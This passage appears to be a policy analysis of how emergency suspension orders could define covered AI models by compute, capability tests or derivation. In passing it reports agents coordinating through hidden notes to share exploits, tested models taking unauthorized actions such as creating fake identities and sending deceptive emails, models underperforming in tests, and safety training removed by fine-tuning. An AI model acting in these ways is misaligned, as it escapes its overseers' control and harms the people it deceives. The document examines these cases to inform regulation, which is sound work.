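A strong model can fall well below the compute thresholds. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek used it as the base for R1, released in January 2025, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on math and programming tests. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore have covered GPT-4, a weaker model from 2023, but not R1.

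Reasoning models such as R1 and o1 write out long chains of working before they answer, and training-compute thresholds do not count the extra compute this takes. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can usually replace about 99 percent of the training compute. On math and coding, they think that 100,000 to a million times more could make up for cutting training compute to a thousandth or even a ten-thousandth. These figures are rough and the trade-off has limits, but they suggest that a model trained with 10^25 operations could sometimes perform as well as one trained with 10^27.

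The developer or user pays for that extra compute with every answer. This would discourage Alder from using the method in a chat app with millions of customers, but it might not discourage a spy agency that needs only a few hundred good answers. The capacity to run AI agents has also grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity overall, according to a November 2026 analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page.

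Developers also have commercial reasons to move in this direction. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch's Josh You that a training run of 10^27 operations would need at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI would have had to set aside around half its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

Pistillo and Villalobos recommend also counting the compute a model uses to answer requests. That would be awkward in a suspension order, because the amount varies from one request to the next. The same copy of Kestrel could move in and out of the covered class whenever a user changed how long it spends on an answer.

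### Should the number go up or down?

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had only two models above 10^26, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4.

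Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its low and high scenarios for 2027 were 10 and 80. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave similar median forecasts:

| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| End of 2028 | 165 | 81 |

The true numbers could be higher. Epoch includes only publicly known models, and it groups a base model with everything its developer made from it by further training, while a law might treat each modified version as a separate model.

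It may be manageable for a statute to cover 30 or even 80 models, since most will never receive an order. But an order that suspended every model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have stopped one or two known models in mid-2025. At the start of 2027 it could stop dozens, and hospitals and banks would depend on many of them.

Growth in compute is a reason to raise the threshold, while better algorithms are a reason to lower it. The EU has mostly faced pressure to raise it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher number to reduce the burden on their own companies. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and made reviewing it one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*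 (2026). Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to an update by April. Its powers to enforce the rules began on August 2.

California's Department of Technology must assess by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether SB 53's definition still fits the technology.

The FRONTIER Act is more restrictive. Under the July 2026 text, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold by regulation but not lower it. The official would have to review the threshold at least every two years and consider "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". This is an odd instruction, because better algorithms are the main reason to lower the threshold. One argument for the one-way power is that it protects small developers from an agency that keeps extending its reach. But if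 a new R1 trained with 3 × 10^24 operations turned out to be dangerous, the Under Secretary could not bring it into the covered class unless Congress amended the statute.

One alternative is to measure effective compute, which *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes as a way to account for better algorithms. If engineers learn to get the same performance from half the operations, each operation counts double. But someone has to measure the improvement, usually by testing models, so a developer can no longer get the figure just by counting operations from its own records.

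Drafters could also tie the threshold to the largest training run so far, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of its compute. In Epoch AI's median scenario, developers would release only about 11 notable models that meet this threshold in 2030. However, the largest run may be secret. Whether Heron is covered would also depend on its rivals, as it would under the moving definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

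### Ways to stay under the line

The simplest way to avoid a threshold is to stop training just below it. Alder could have trained Kestrel on up to 41.7 trillion tokens before reaching 10^26, so it lost little performance by stopping at 40 trillion. Under the scaling formula that Pistillo and Villalobos use, training with 4 percent less compute would raise the model's prediction error by about 0.6 percent, which is below the 2 percent they treat as the smallest difference that tests can reliably detect.

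Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers who stop at the threshold will leave their models less accurate and more harmful than further training would have made them. That is plausible for a company that wanted to go far beyond the threshold, but not for one that stops 4 percent early. With a second, lower threshold for reporting, officials could at least see which models had stopped just short. Two of the proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* work this way, with licensing or monitoring from 10^25 and a ban from 10^27.

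Alder could also train Kestrel with 9.6 × 10^25 operations and sell the weights to another company, Birch, which does the reinforcement learning. Alder's model would stay below the threshold, and Birch would do only 5 × 10^24 operations itself. The FRONTIER Act counts later training that "the developer" applies to an earlier model. A court would probably add the two companies' training together, because the bill also counts the original run, but Birch could argue that it never trained a frontier model. The drafters could settle this by counting all training that contributed to the weights, whoever did it. The European Commission already counts the compute used to produce any existing weights that a developer merges or builds on.

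The Commission's rules on synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model, leave a larger gap. If Heron wrote all 40 trillion of Kestrel's training tokens, generating them would add 3.2 × 10^25 operations and bring Kestrel's total to 1.28 × 10^26. But the Commission does not count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. If Alder posted the tokens online before using them, Kestrel's total would fall back to 9.6 × 10^25, though Alder's competitors could then train on the same text.

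The Commission also would not count the 3 × 10^26 operations used to train Heron, even though Kestrel learned from Heron's answers. This distillation gap may be the most useful one for a company that already has a powerful model. Pistillo and Villalobos found that distilled models can be up to about ten times smaller than the models they learned from. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60 percent less compute than other models with the same performance. Most of this evidence comes from small, older models, so the savings may differ for frontier models.

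Developers can also expand a small model into a larger one instead of starting from scratch, which Pistillo and Villalobos estimate saves 20 to 76 percent of the compute. With a 76 percent saving, Alder could build the equivalent of a 1.2 × 10^26-operation model with 2.9 × 10^25 operations. Pistillo and Villalobos would correct for such savings when applying a threshold, so a distilled model might count as having used up to ten times its actual compute. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure these savings, and a company facing a suspension would dispute the multiplier.

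Finally, a developer could hide a run, and this gets easier as data centers grow. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, a company with computing power equal to a million H100 chips could do dozens of GPT-4-scale training runs at once, and OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. A run just above the EU threshold would hardly stand out from the company's other work.

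### Nvidia's chips for China

A company has already designed around a technical threshold in US export controls on AI chips. In October 2022, BIS, the agency that later restricted Fable 5, limited sales of advanced chips to China. The main control covered a chip only if it had a processing score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processed.

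Nvidia's A100 chip could perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its score was 312 × 16 = 4,992. It exchanged data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, which put it under the control. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. The new chip had the same processing score but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so Nvidia could sell it without a license.

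In 2023 the company did the same with its next chip, the H100. The Chinese version, the H800, had a score of about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but it also exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. The slower connection was a handicap because developers spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Good engineers could work around much of it, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s.

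BIS changed the metric in October 2023, about eleven months after the A800 went on the market. It stopped using connection speed and controlled any data-center chip with a score of 4,800 or more, which covered both the A800 and the H800. It also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density measure, a manufacturer could have replaced one powerful chip with several small ones, each scoring below 4,800.

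Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The new controls began at a score of 2,400 for chips of that density, so the H20 was again just below the threshold. It was much slower than the H100 at training but had faster memory, which made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia directly that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, but BIS did not write a third formula to cover the chip. The government began granting licenses that summer.

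In the first round, Nvidia avoided the 2022 rule by reducing the chip specification its customers would miss least. Reducing one was enough because the rule covered only chips that met both of its thresholds. A definition that requires both 10^26 operations and a minimum training cost has the same weakness. BIS could respond by replacing the metric and widening the control. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could do neither, even if developers routinely stopped training at 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

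## Can an order cover models by what they can do?

A capability threshold covers models based on what they can do, and it is harder to design around than the limits on Nvidia's chips were. If an order covers every model that can break into computer networks, Alder can get Heron out of the order only by making it worse at this, which is what officials want. A cheap model such as DeepSeek's R1 would not be exempt just because its training used little compute. But somebody has to measure the capability, and the result depends heavily on how they do it.

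### From a harm to a score

Suppose officials fear that criminals with little training will use AI to break into hospital networks. They can't test for that directly, so they choose proxy tasks. They might take 200 software packages with known flaws, run each on an isolated computer, and hide a file there that only an intruder could read. A model completes a task by retrieving the file. Officials then set a threshold, such as completing half the tasks, and specify the test conditions, including the tools the model gets, the number of attempts, the computing power it may use, and whether its safeguards are on.

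The order could then cover "any model that, given a command line and $500 of computing per task, completes at least 100 of the 200 test tasks without human help". Alder's engineers would understand this definition if they had access to the tasks.

The tasks may be a poor measure of the harm a model could do. A model could complete all 200 tasks and still fail in a real hospital, where staff might notice an intruder. Another model might do badly on the tasks because the test packages are unlike the old software that hospitals run. Officials also can't run the test before training starts, so compute is still useful as a first filter.

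### A high score is not the same as a high risk

Heron would get the same score whether Alder kept it on locked servers or published the weights, but the risk would be very different. Risk also depends on who can reach the model, what the safeguards stop, how well the targets are defended and what help attackers could get elsewhere.

The FRONTIER Act would base emergency orders on risk. The Commerce Department could suspend a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk that the model materially contributes to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, or to at least $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

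- give help that isn't otherwise publicly available in developing or releasing a cyber weapon or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear one
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The definition gives figures for deaths and damage but not for probability. A one-in-ten chance of a billion-dollar attack next year is surely material, but a one-in-ten-thousand chance may or may not be. Two officials who agreed on every fact about Heron could therefore still disagree about whether the bill covers it.

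The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up over many incidents. If criminals used Heron in 10,000 separate ransomware attacks that each did $200,000 of damage, the total would be $2 billion, but no single attack would come close to the threshold. Officials would have to argue that the attacks were all one incident.

The condition that help is not "otherwise publicly available" requires comparing a model with others. It would have mattered in the June dispute, when Anthropic reported that weaker models could reproduce the exploit Fable 5 had written. Heron could also arguably drop out of the first category without changing, if another company published an open-weight model that gave the same help.

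The word "imminent" may add less than it seems to. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, so the risk has to be close, but the deaths or damage do not. The department could argue that any dangerous model already in use poses a "present" risk. A court would probably require more, since otherwise "imminent" would have no effect.

It can be easier to show that something has happened than that it might happen. The bill separately lists four kinds of "critical safety incidents" that developers must report, and *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of them require no actual harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. But none of these is enough for an emergency order, because officials would still have to argue that the incident shows a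 risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

Whether a definition uses capability or risk also affects how a suspension ends. If Alder repairs a filter, the risk from Heron may fall far enough for officials to lift the order. A threshold on what the bare model can do would still cover Heron, because the repair doesn't change the weights.

### The classified threshold

The US government adopted a capability-based definition ten days before the Fable 5 letter. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. The order applies to "covered frontier models" but doesn't specify which models qualify. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and to decide how capable a model must be to be covered. After consulting other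 officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides which models meet that threshold.

The executive order sets up a voluntary review in which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected partners. It does not suspend anything, and it expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Still, *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a possible move away from the compute thresholds the federal government previously relied on.

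On August 4, officials went through the finished framework with a group of companies at the White House, but did not publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing people briefed on the meetings, that a covered model has to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. The framework does not clearly define the last two. "National security risks" also sounds broader than the cyber capabilities in the executive order, and could include help with biological weapons.

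The one clear criterion excludes open-weight models. This exclusion makes more sense as a practical limit than as a way to track danger. The models that worry Washington most include open-weight releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). But a review before release requires a developer willing to hand over its model and wait, and Chinese companies have little reason to do so.

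Officials restricted a model before they finished defining which models the framework covered. On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved. O'Brien (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that the framework was still incomplete at the time. OpenAI had agreed to the limit, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

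By October, outsiders knew little more. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described a de facto licensing system and listed which models it covers among the unknowns. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges models against it, so no outsider can catch mistakes. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued to obtain the framework on September 1 (*Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement that month, but the White House later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

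### Complying with a line nobody can see

Officials could use a classified threshold to choose a target and then serve Alder with an order that names Heron. Alder would know what to turn off, even if it never learned why. But developers wouldn't know whether a general ban on "any model above the classified threshold" covered their models, and in the United States such a ban would probably be open to challenge as unconstitutionally vague.

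Companies need to plan even when orders name a model. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that developers wanted to know early whether the framework would cover models they were still building. In June, Cooper and colleagues advised companies to assess whether their models were likely to meet the threshold, although the government had not yet set it and would share it only "as appropriate".

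The executive order lets developers ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. That works for a voluntary review, where the worst outcome is usually a month's delay. In a suspension regime, a company might not ask if it feared that asking would lead to an order. Officials could reduce that fear by promising not to act on the answer until the company has had time to fix the problem.

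Guessing has also become harder. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used to publish results from its tests of advanced models, which gave outsiders some idea of what the government measured. In June, Senator Budd wrote to two White House officials about reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing them (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

According to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, mainly large companies have read the framework, and a coalition of groups from the left and right wants it published. Smaller companies have the most trouble because only developers that attended the briefings can plan a release around the criteria.

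*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests following the example of older export controls. For decades, the government published simple technical limits, such as encryption key length or processor speed, so that companies could work out their obligations, but kept its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and a rough screen based on compute or capability, while classifying only the detailed tests.

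There are good reasons to keep the tasks themselves secret. If Alder had the 200 test packages, it could train Heron to fail only those, and a hostile government could learn which weaknesses American officials worry about. But the test's subject and threshold needn't be secret, just as students usually know the subject and pass mark of an exam without seeing the questions.

### The EU's published criteria

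The EU publishes its subjects but not a pass mark. To designate a model below the AI Act's compute threshold, the European Commission has to find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, using seven criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of weights
- the quality or size of the training data
- the training compute
- the kinds of input and output, such as text or images
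- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once a model has 10,000 registered business users there
- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth criterion measures capability directly. The first four describe how developers built the model and what it handles, and the last two measure how widely people use it. A popular but mediocre model could therefore score well on some criteria, and a very capable model that its developer kept for internal use would have no market reach.

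The Act doesn't give the criteria weights or minimum scores, so a developer couldn't calculate the outcome in advance. But the developer would know what the Commission would consider and could prepare evidence on each point. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists.

Designation brings extra safety duties, but the model can stay on sale, so some vagueness in the criteria does limited harm. Alder could ask for a reassessment six months after the decision if it had new reasons. That would be a long wait for a company whose product was switched off, so a suspension order based on similar criteria would need a much faster way to correct mistakes.

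### Scores close to the threshold

Even an exact, public threshold depends on a measurement, and every measurement has some error. Suppose that in the earlier test, with 200 tasks and a threshold of 50 percent, Heron's true success rate is 48 percent, meaning the share it would complete over an endless supply of similar tasks. Heron should fall short of the threshold, but the 200 tasks are only a sample, and it may reach 50 percent if they happen to suit it.

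For a success rate *p* and *n* independent tasks, the typical error in the score is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.48 × 0.52/200) ≈ 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points. Heron is only 2 points below the threshold, which is less than the typical error. Using the normal approximation (a bell curve), it would reach 50 percent in roughly 29 percent of tests. A model with a true rate of 52 percent, which the order ought to cover, would fall short just as often.

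Larger tests help, but slowly:

| Tasks | Chance that a 48 percent model reaches 50 percent |
|---|---|
| 50 | 39% |
| 200 | 29% |
| 800 | 13% |
| 2,000 | 4% |

These figures assume that results on different tasks are independent. If the 200 tasks consisted of 40 groups of five near-identical ones, the test would be about as informative as one with 40 tasks, and the chance of a wrong result would rise to 40 percent.

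Repeating the test can make wrong decisions more likely if the rules let someone choose among the results. If officials tested Heron three times on fresh sets of 200 tasks and acted on the highest score, they would wrongly cover it about 64 percent of the time. If the developer of a 52 percent model reported only the lowest of three scores, the model would escape coverage equally often. An order should therefore specify in advance how many tests count and how to combine them.

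Drafters can also build in a margin. If the order required a score of 56 percent, a model with a true rate of exactly 50 percent would reach it less than 5 percent of the time. But the order would then miss a model with a true rate of 55 percent about 60 percent of the time. Whether the margin is worthwhile depends on whether wrongly suspending a model would do more harm than missing one the order should cover. For a model used by thousands of hospitals, officials might want the margin. For one that may help a terrorist make a virus, they might prefer to set the required score below 50 percent, so that the order suspends the model even when the result is uncertain.

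### Tools, attempts and safeguards

A test's conditions can change a score much more than chance does. Suppose Heron has a 20 percent chance of completing a task on each attempt. With one attempt it will usually fail, but with ten independent attempts its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. A real attacker can often keep trying, so a single-attempt test would understate the danger. But a test with unlimited attempts might cover models that would set off an alarm long before they succeeded.

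A model's test score also depends on its tools and on the tester's effort. A model that can only write text has to get its code right without running it, while one with a command line can run the code, read the error message and try again. An expert who spends a month writing instructions and connecting specialized software may get results that a quick test would miss. An order that defines the models it covers by a score is therefore incomplete unless it also specifies the test conditions.

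Several copies working together can also do things that one copy can't. Nolan describes how AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation of an unreleased model struggled with their assigned security tasks and began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They then shared partial exploits and divided up the work. De Mooy argues that testing a single model will miss such risks, because they depend on which models call on each other and which tools and data those models can reach. Models may also perform below their real ability in tests.

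Test results can also depend on whether a model's safeguards are on. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differed only in their safeguards, so testers who turned these off would get essentially the same result for both. If testers left the safeguards on, Fable 5's score would mostly reflect Opus 4.8, the older model that answered hacking requests in its place.

Whether to test a model with its safeguards on or off depends on the danger. Safeguards should be off if officials worry about theft or publication of the weights, or about what the developer's own staff could do, because people with that kind of access would not have to get past the filters. If the danger comes from ordinary customers, the safeguards should stay on while skilled testers try to break them, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. An order could use both settings, defining the covered class by tests of the model without safeguards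 and suspending a particular product only if its safeguards fail.

Testing a model without its safeguards can be dangerous. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards. According to Nolan, the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, including creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. A regulator that made such tests a condition of every order would need secure places to run them.

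### Weak tests and narrow labels

A company that wants its model to stay below a capability threshold has a reason to test it badly. Alder could give Heron one attempt per task, outdated tools and generic instructions, then truthfully report a low score. It could also test an early version and release a better one. American officials seem to have anticipated this, since Axios reports that they asked for models as close to public release as possible.

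Companies also have a commercial reason not to understate what their models can do, because they like to advertise high scores. A developer that tells customers its model finds more software flaws than any rival will struggle to convince a regulator that the model can't hack. But companies can advertise general programming skill without mentioning the dangerous uses.

The simplest remedy is to have someone other than the developer run the tests. The Federation of American Scientists recommends federally funded research centers, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, as outside assessors. These centers already have secure facilities and staff with relevant experience, and they don't depend on the developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. An order could also use the best valid result from any qualified tester, so that a weak test by the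 developer wouldn't determine whether a model is covered.

Alder might instead argue that the definition doesn't apply to the kind of model it has built. The FRONTIER Act covers only models that are adaptable to many tasks, so Alder could sell Heron as "Heron Code Review" and have the interface refuse every other request. The weights would be as capable as before, so officials can judge generality from them and ignore the product's label. A truly narrow model is harder to cover, though one built only to find software flaws might be just as dangerous as Heron. There's little reason to limit an order about hacking to general models.

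The reported American criteria cover only closed-source models, so a developer could take a model outside the framework by publishing its weights. Most companies wouldn't give away their best product to avoid a 30-day review. A suspension lasting months would give them a stronger reason to publish, and nobody could undo the release afterward.

### Fixed scores go out of date

PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international halt to training more powerful AI, once used a test score as part of its definition. It wanted to stop developers from going beyond GPT-4, and took a score of about 86 percent on a test called MMLU as one sign that a model had done so. MMLU has roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent when OpenAI released it in March 2023, higher than any other model at the time.

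The lead had disappeared by December 2024, when DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.5 percent and Meta's Llama 3.3, an open-weight model with only 70 billion weights, scored 86 percent. In less than two years, a threshold set at the level of the world's most advanced model had reached models that anyone could download. Scores were also nearing the test's maximum. Researchers who checked a sample of the questions estimated that about 6 percent contained errors, so the difference between two very high scores meant little. The questions had been public since 2020, and some models had probably been trained on them.

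LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, expects thresholds to drift like this by default. But a capability threshold doesn't always have to rise as models improve. MMLU went out of date so quickly because it measured general knowledge, which PauseAI used as a proxy for being more advanced than GPT-4. If a test measures whether a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, a model that passes is just as dangerous when fifty others also pass. Officials would have good reason to raise that threshold only if something outside the models changed, such as a vaccine becoming available.

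A definition tied to the "state of the art" updates automatically, but it can stop covering a model that is still dangerous. If Birch releases a much stronger model than Heron, Heron is no longer state of the art, even though it can still break into the same hospital networks. For a suspension, officials would do better to keep the definition of the harm fixed and regularly replace the tasks used to test for it, so that each new test measures the same ability with material the models haven't seen.

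## Which modified copies and descendants should an order reach?

Suppose an order names the model Heron, and the developer Alder fine-tunes it the next morning. Officials could test the new version, but that might take weeks, and Alder could then fine-tune it again. An order can avoid this problem by covering both Heron and any model developers make from it. Drafters still have to decide which methods of deriving a model the order covers, and how much of the original must remain.

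The July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act, the U.S. House of Representatives bill, sets two defaults in section 8(d)(3). An emergency order applies to any model produced by modifying a named model's weights, "including by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, quantization, pruning, or merging with another model". It also applies to any model "developed after service of the order" whose training relied "in substantial part" on the named model's outputs, weights or internal representations. The Commerce Secretary can depart from either default in a particular order and can add models by name.

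The clause on altered copies may not survive revision of the July bill, H.R. 9925, which the U.S. House of Representatives referred to its Energy and Commerce Committee. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan released a summary of a revised version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Even if the new summary doesn't mention the clause, the revised bill could still contain it, because the July summary from her office left it out too. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models, so it needs some rule about altered copies.

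### Changing the weights

Fine-tuning is the most common of the five operations in the first clause. Training Heron on 2 billion tokens of a bank's own documents takes about 4.8 × 10^21 computing operations, or 0.0016 percent of the compute used to train Heron originally. Small runs can still change a model's behavior greatly. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, and it can add new skills.

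Quantization stores each weight less precisely. Heron uses 16 bits per weight. Using 4 bits instead shrinks the file from 800 gigabytes to 200, but each weight can then take only 16 values, so engineers round it to the nearest one. Nearly every weight changes, but the model usually performs almost as well as before. In pruning, engineers delete the weights that contribute least, then often retrain the model briefly to recover lost performance. Light pruning makes little difference, while heavy pruning can destroy skills, including dangerous ones.

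The simplest way to merge two models with the same architecture is to average each pair of corresponding weights:

w = (1 − a) × w₁ + a × w₂

Here w₁ and w₂ are the values of the same weight in the two models, and *a* is the second model's share. Averaging two separately trained networks usually produces gibberish, because their intermediate values are in different orders. Averaging works much better if both models started from the same weights.

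Engineers can also fine-tune Heron without touching its original file. They leave a table of weights W alone and train two much thinner tables, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, it holds about 268 million weights. With a width of 16, B and A together hold about 524,000, or 0.2 percent as many. A company could distribute B and A as a separate file and argue that it had not modified Heron's weights. That argument shouldn't help it escape an order, because the file is useless without Heron, which the order names.

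The first clause sets no minimum amount of change and no cutoff date, so it covers both a copy with one altered bit, which an order that identifies models by hash would miss, and versions that customers fine-tuned a year before the order.

An order that covers a named model and its modifications does not cover the earlier model from which the named one was made. Alder's first long training run produced a base model, which Alder then turned into the finished Heron with reinforcement learning. If the order names only the finished model, it leaves out the base model, and Alder could repeat the reinforcement learning and have a nearly identical model within weeks. The Secretary can prevent this by naming the base model too, since the first run alone used more than 10^26 operations.

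### Learning from the model

The second clause covers distillation. Engineers call the model that learns the student and the model it learns from the teacher. Besides the teacher's text, a developer with fuller access can use the probabilities behind each word. After "The capital of Australia is", Heron might give Canberra 90 percent, Sydney 8 percent and Melbourne 1 percent. A student that sees only the text learns the answer, while one that sees the probabilities also learns which wrong answers are plausible. Engineers adjust the student to reduce

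Σ p × log(p/q)

where *p* is the probability the teacher gives each possible word, *q* is the one the student gives it, and Σ means adding up the results for all the words. The total is zero when the two sets of probabilities match.

Internal representations are the intermediate values that Heron computes between its layers. A student can learn to reproduce these too, but its developer normally needs Heron's weights to obtain them. Training on the weights is less common. If Alder started a small student from a few of Heron's layers, both clauses might apply.

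Outputs can also influence a model's training less directly. If Alder uses Heron's grades as the reward in another model's reinforcement learning, that model is probably training on Heron's outputs. If Heron only selects which human-written web pages to keep in the other model's training data, that model probably isn't training on Heron's outputs. The bill does not address either case.

Developers routinely use one model to write and grade training material for the next. If Heron wrote a third of the training text for Heron 2, the words "in substantial part" would determine whether an order against Heron also stopped Heron 2. The bill doesn't define those words. It requires the new Under Secretary to issue criteria within 180 days for a similar-sounding term, "substantial modification", but that term concerns changes to how developers deploy a model and has no role in this clause.

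The second clause also covers only students of a model "identified in the order". Suppose Alder fine-tunes Heron into Heron Medical and then trains a student on Heron Medical's answers. The order covers Heron Medical as a modified model, but arguably doesn't cover the student, because Heron Medical isn't identified in the order. A student of a student would be left out for the same reason. Drafters could extend the clause to students of every covered model, but they would then need a rule for how many generations to cover, since later ones may have little in common with Heron.

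### A student trained before the order

Suppose Alder finishes a student model called Wren in May, using 10^25 operations, and receives an order against Heron in June. Wren is almost as good at hacking as Heron. It is not a modified model, because it shares none of Heron's weights. The default for derived models does not apply either, because Alder developed Wren before receiving the order.

The Secretary probably couldn't add Wren by name either. The bill allows an order to identify only frontier models, and training Wren used a tenth of the compute needed to qualify as one. The compute used to train Heron doesn't count toward Wren's total. The Secretary might try to remove the date from the default instead, but Alder could reply that the underlying power extends only to frontier models.

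The cutoff protects people who relied on a model before anyone objected to its teacher. A hospital that installed a distilled model last year wouldn't lose it because of a new order against Heron. But the cutoff also gives Alder a reason to distill early, and the bill may give it time to do so, because the Secretary must notify the developer and let it fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, unless the danger is too imminent to wait.

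Alder might need only a few days to train a student model on Heron's output. Suppose it generates 1 trillion tokens with Heron and trains a student with 30 billion weights on them. Generating the tokens takes 8 × 10^23 operations and training takes 1.8 × 10^23. The 25,000 chips that trained Kestrel could do both in about 22 hours if they ran as fast as they did in that training. Generating text usually uses chips less efficiently than training does, so several days would be more realistic.

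It is also unclear when a company has "developed" a model. Alder might start training before service and finish afterward. Or it might fine-tune Wren in July to repair a security flaw. Officials could then treat the repaired version as a new model developed after service, which would give Alder a reason not to repair the flaw.

### A merge with a 5 percent share

Suppose Birch licensed Heron's base model and built its own model, Plover, from it. An order that names only the finished Heron doesn't cover Plover. Birch then makes a merged model from 95 percent Plover and 5 percent Heron. If w₀ is a weight in the base model, the corresponding weight in the merged model is

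w = w₀ + 0.95 × (w_Plover − w₀) + 0.05 × (w_Heron − w₀)

The merged model therefore contains 5 percent of the change that turned the base model into Heron. That may be too little to carry over Heron's hacking skill, though only a test could confirm this. Under the bill's wording, the order covers the merged model anyway, and would do so even if the share were 0.05 percent. Birch could argue that it modified Plover and used Heron only as an ingredient, but the clause expressly includes merging and doesn't distinguish between the two models.

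A minimum share would be hard to write because the same percentage can describe different kinds of merge. Five percent could also mean that Birch copied 4 of Heron's 80 layers intact, which might affect the result quite differently from averaging. The simplest rule is to cover every merge at first, then exempt those that tests show to be harmless.

### Heron's answers on the open web

People post Heron's answers on forums, in product reviews and in software repositories. Suppose that after the order, Birch trains a new model on 20 trillion tokens of web text and doesn't know that Heron wrote 0.5 percent of them. That is 100 billion tokens, but most people wouldn't call 0.5 percent a substantial part.

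However, deliberate distillation can involve an even smaller share of a model's training data. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly written with its R1 model, to fine-tune several existing open-weight models. One was a 32-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba had trained on 18 trillion tokens. Even at 10,000 tokens per example, DeepSeek's examples would add less than 0.05 percent to that. DeepSeek reported that the fine-tuned model solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 63.6 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini.

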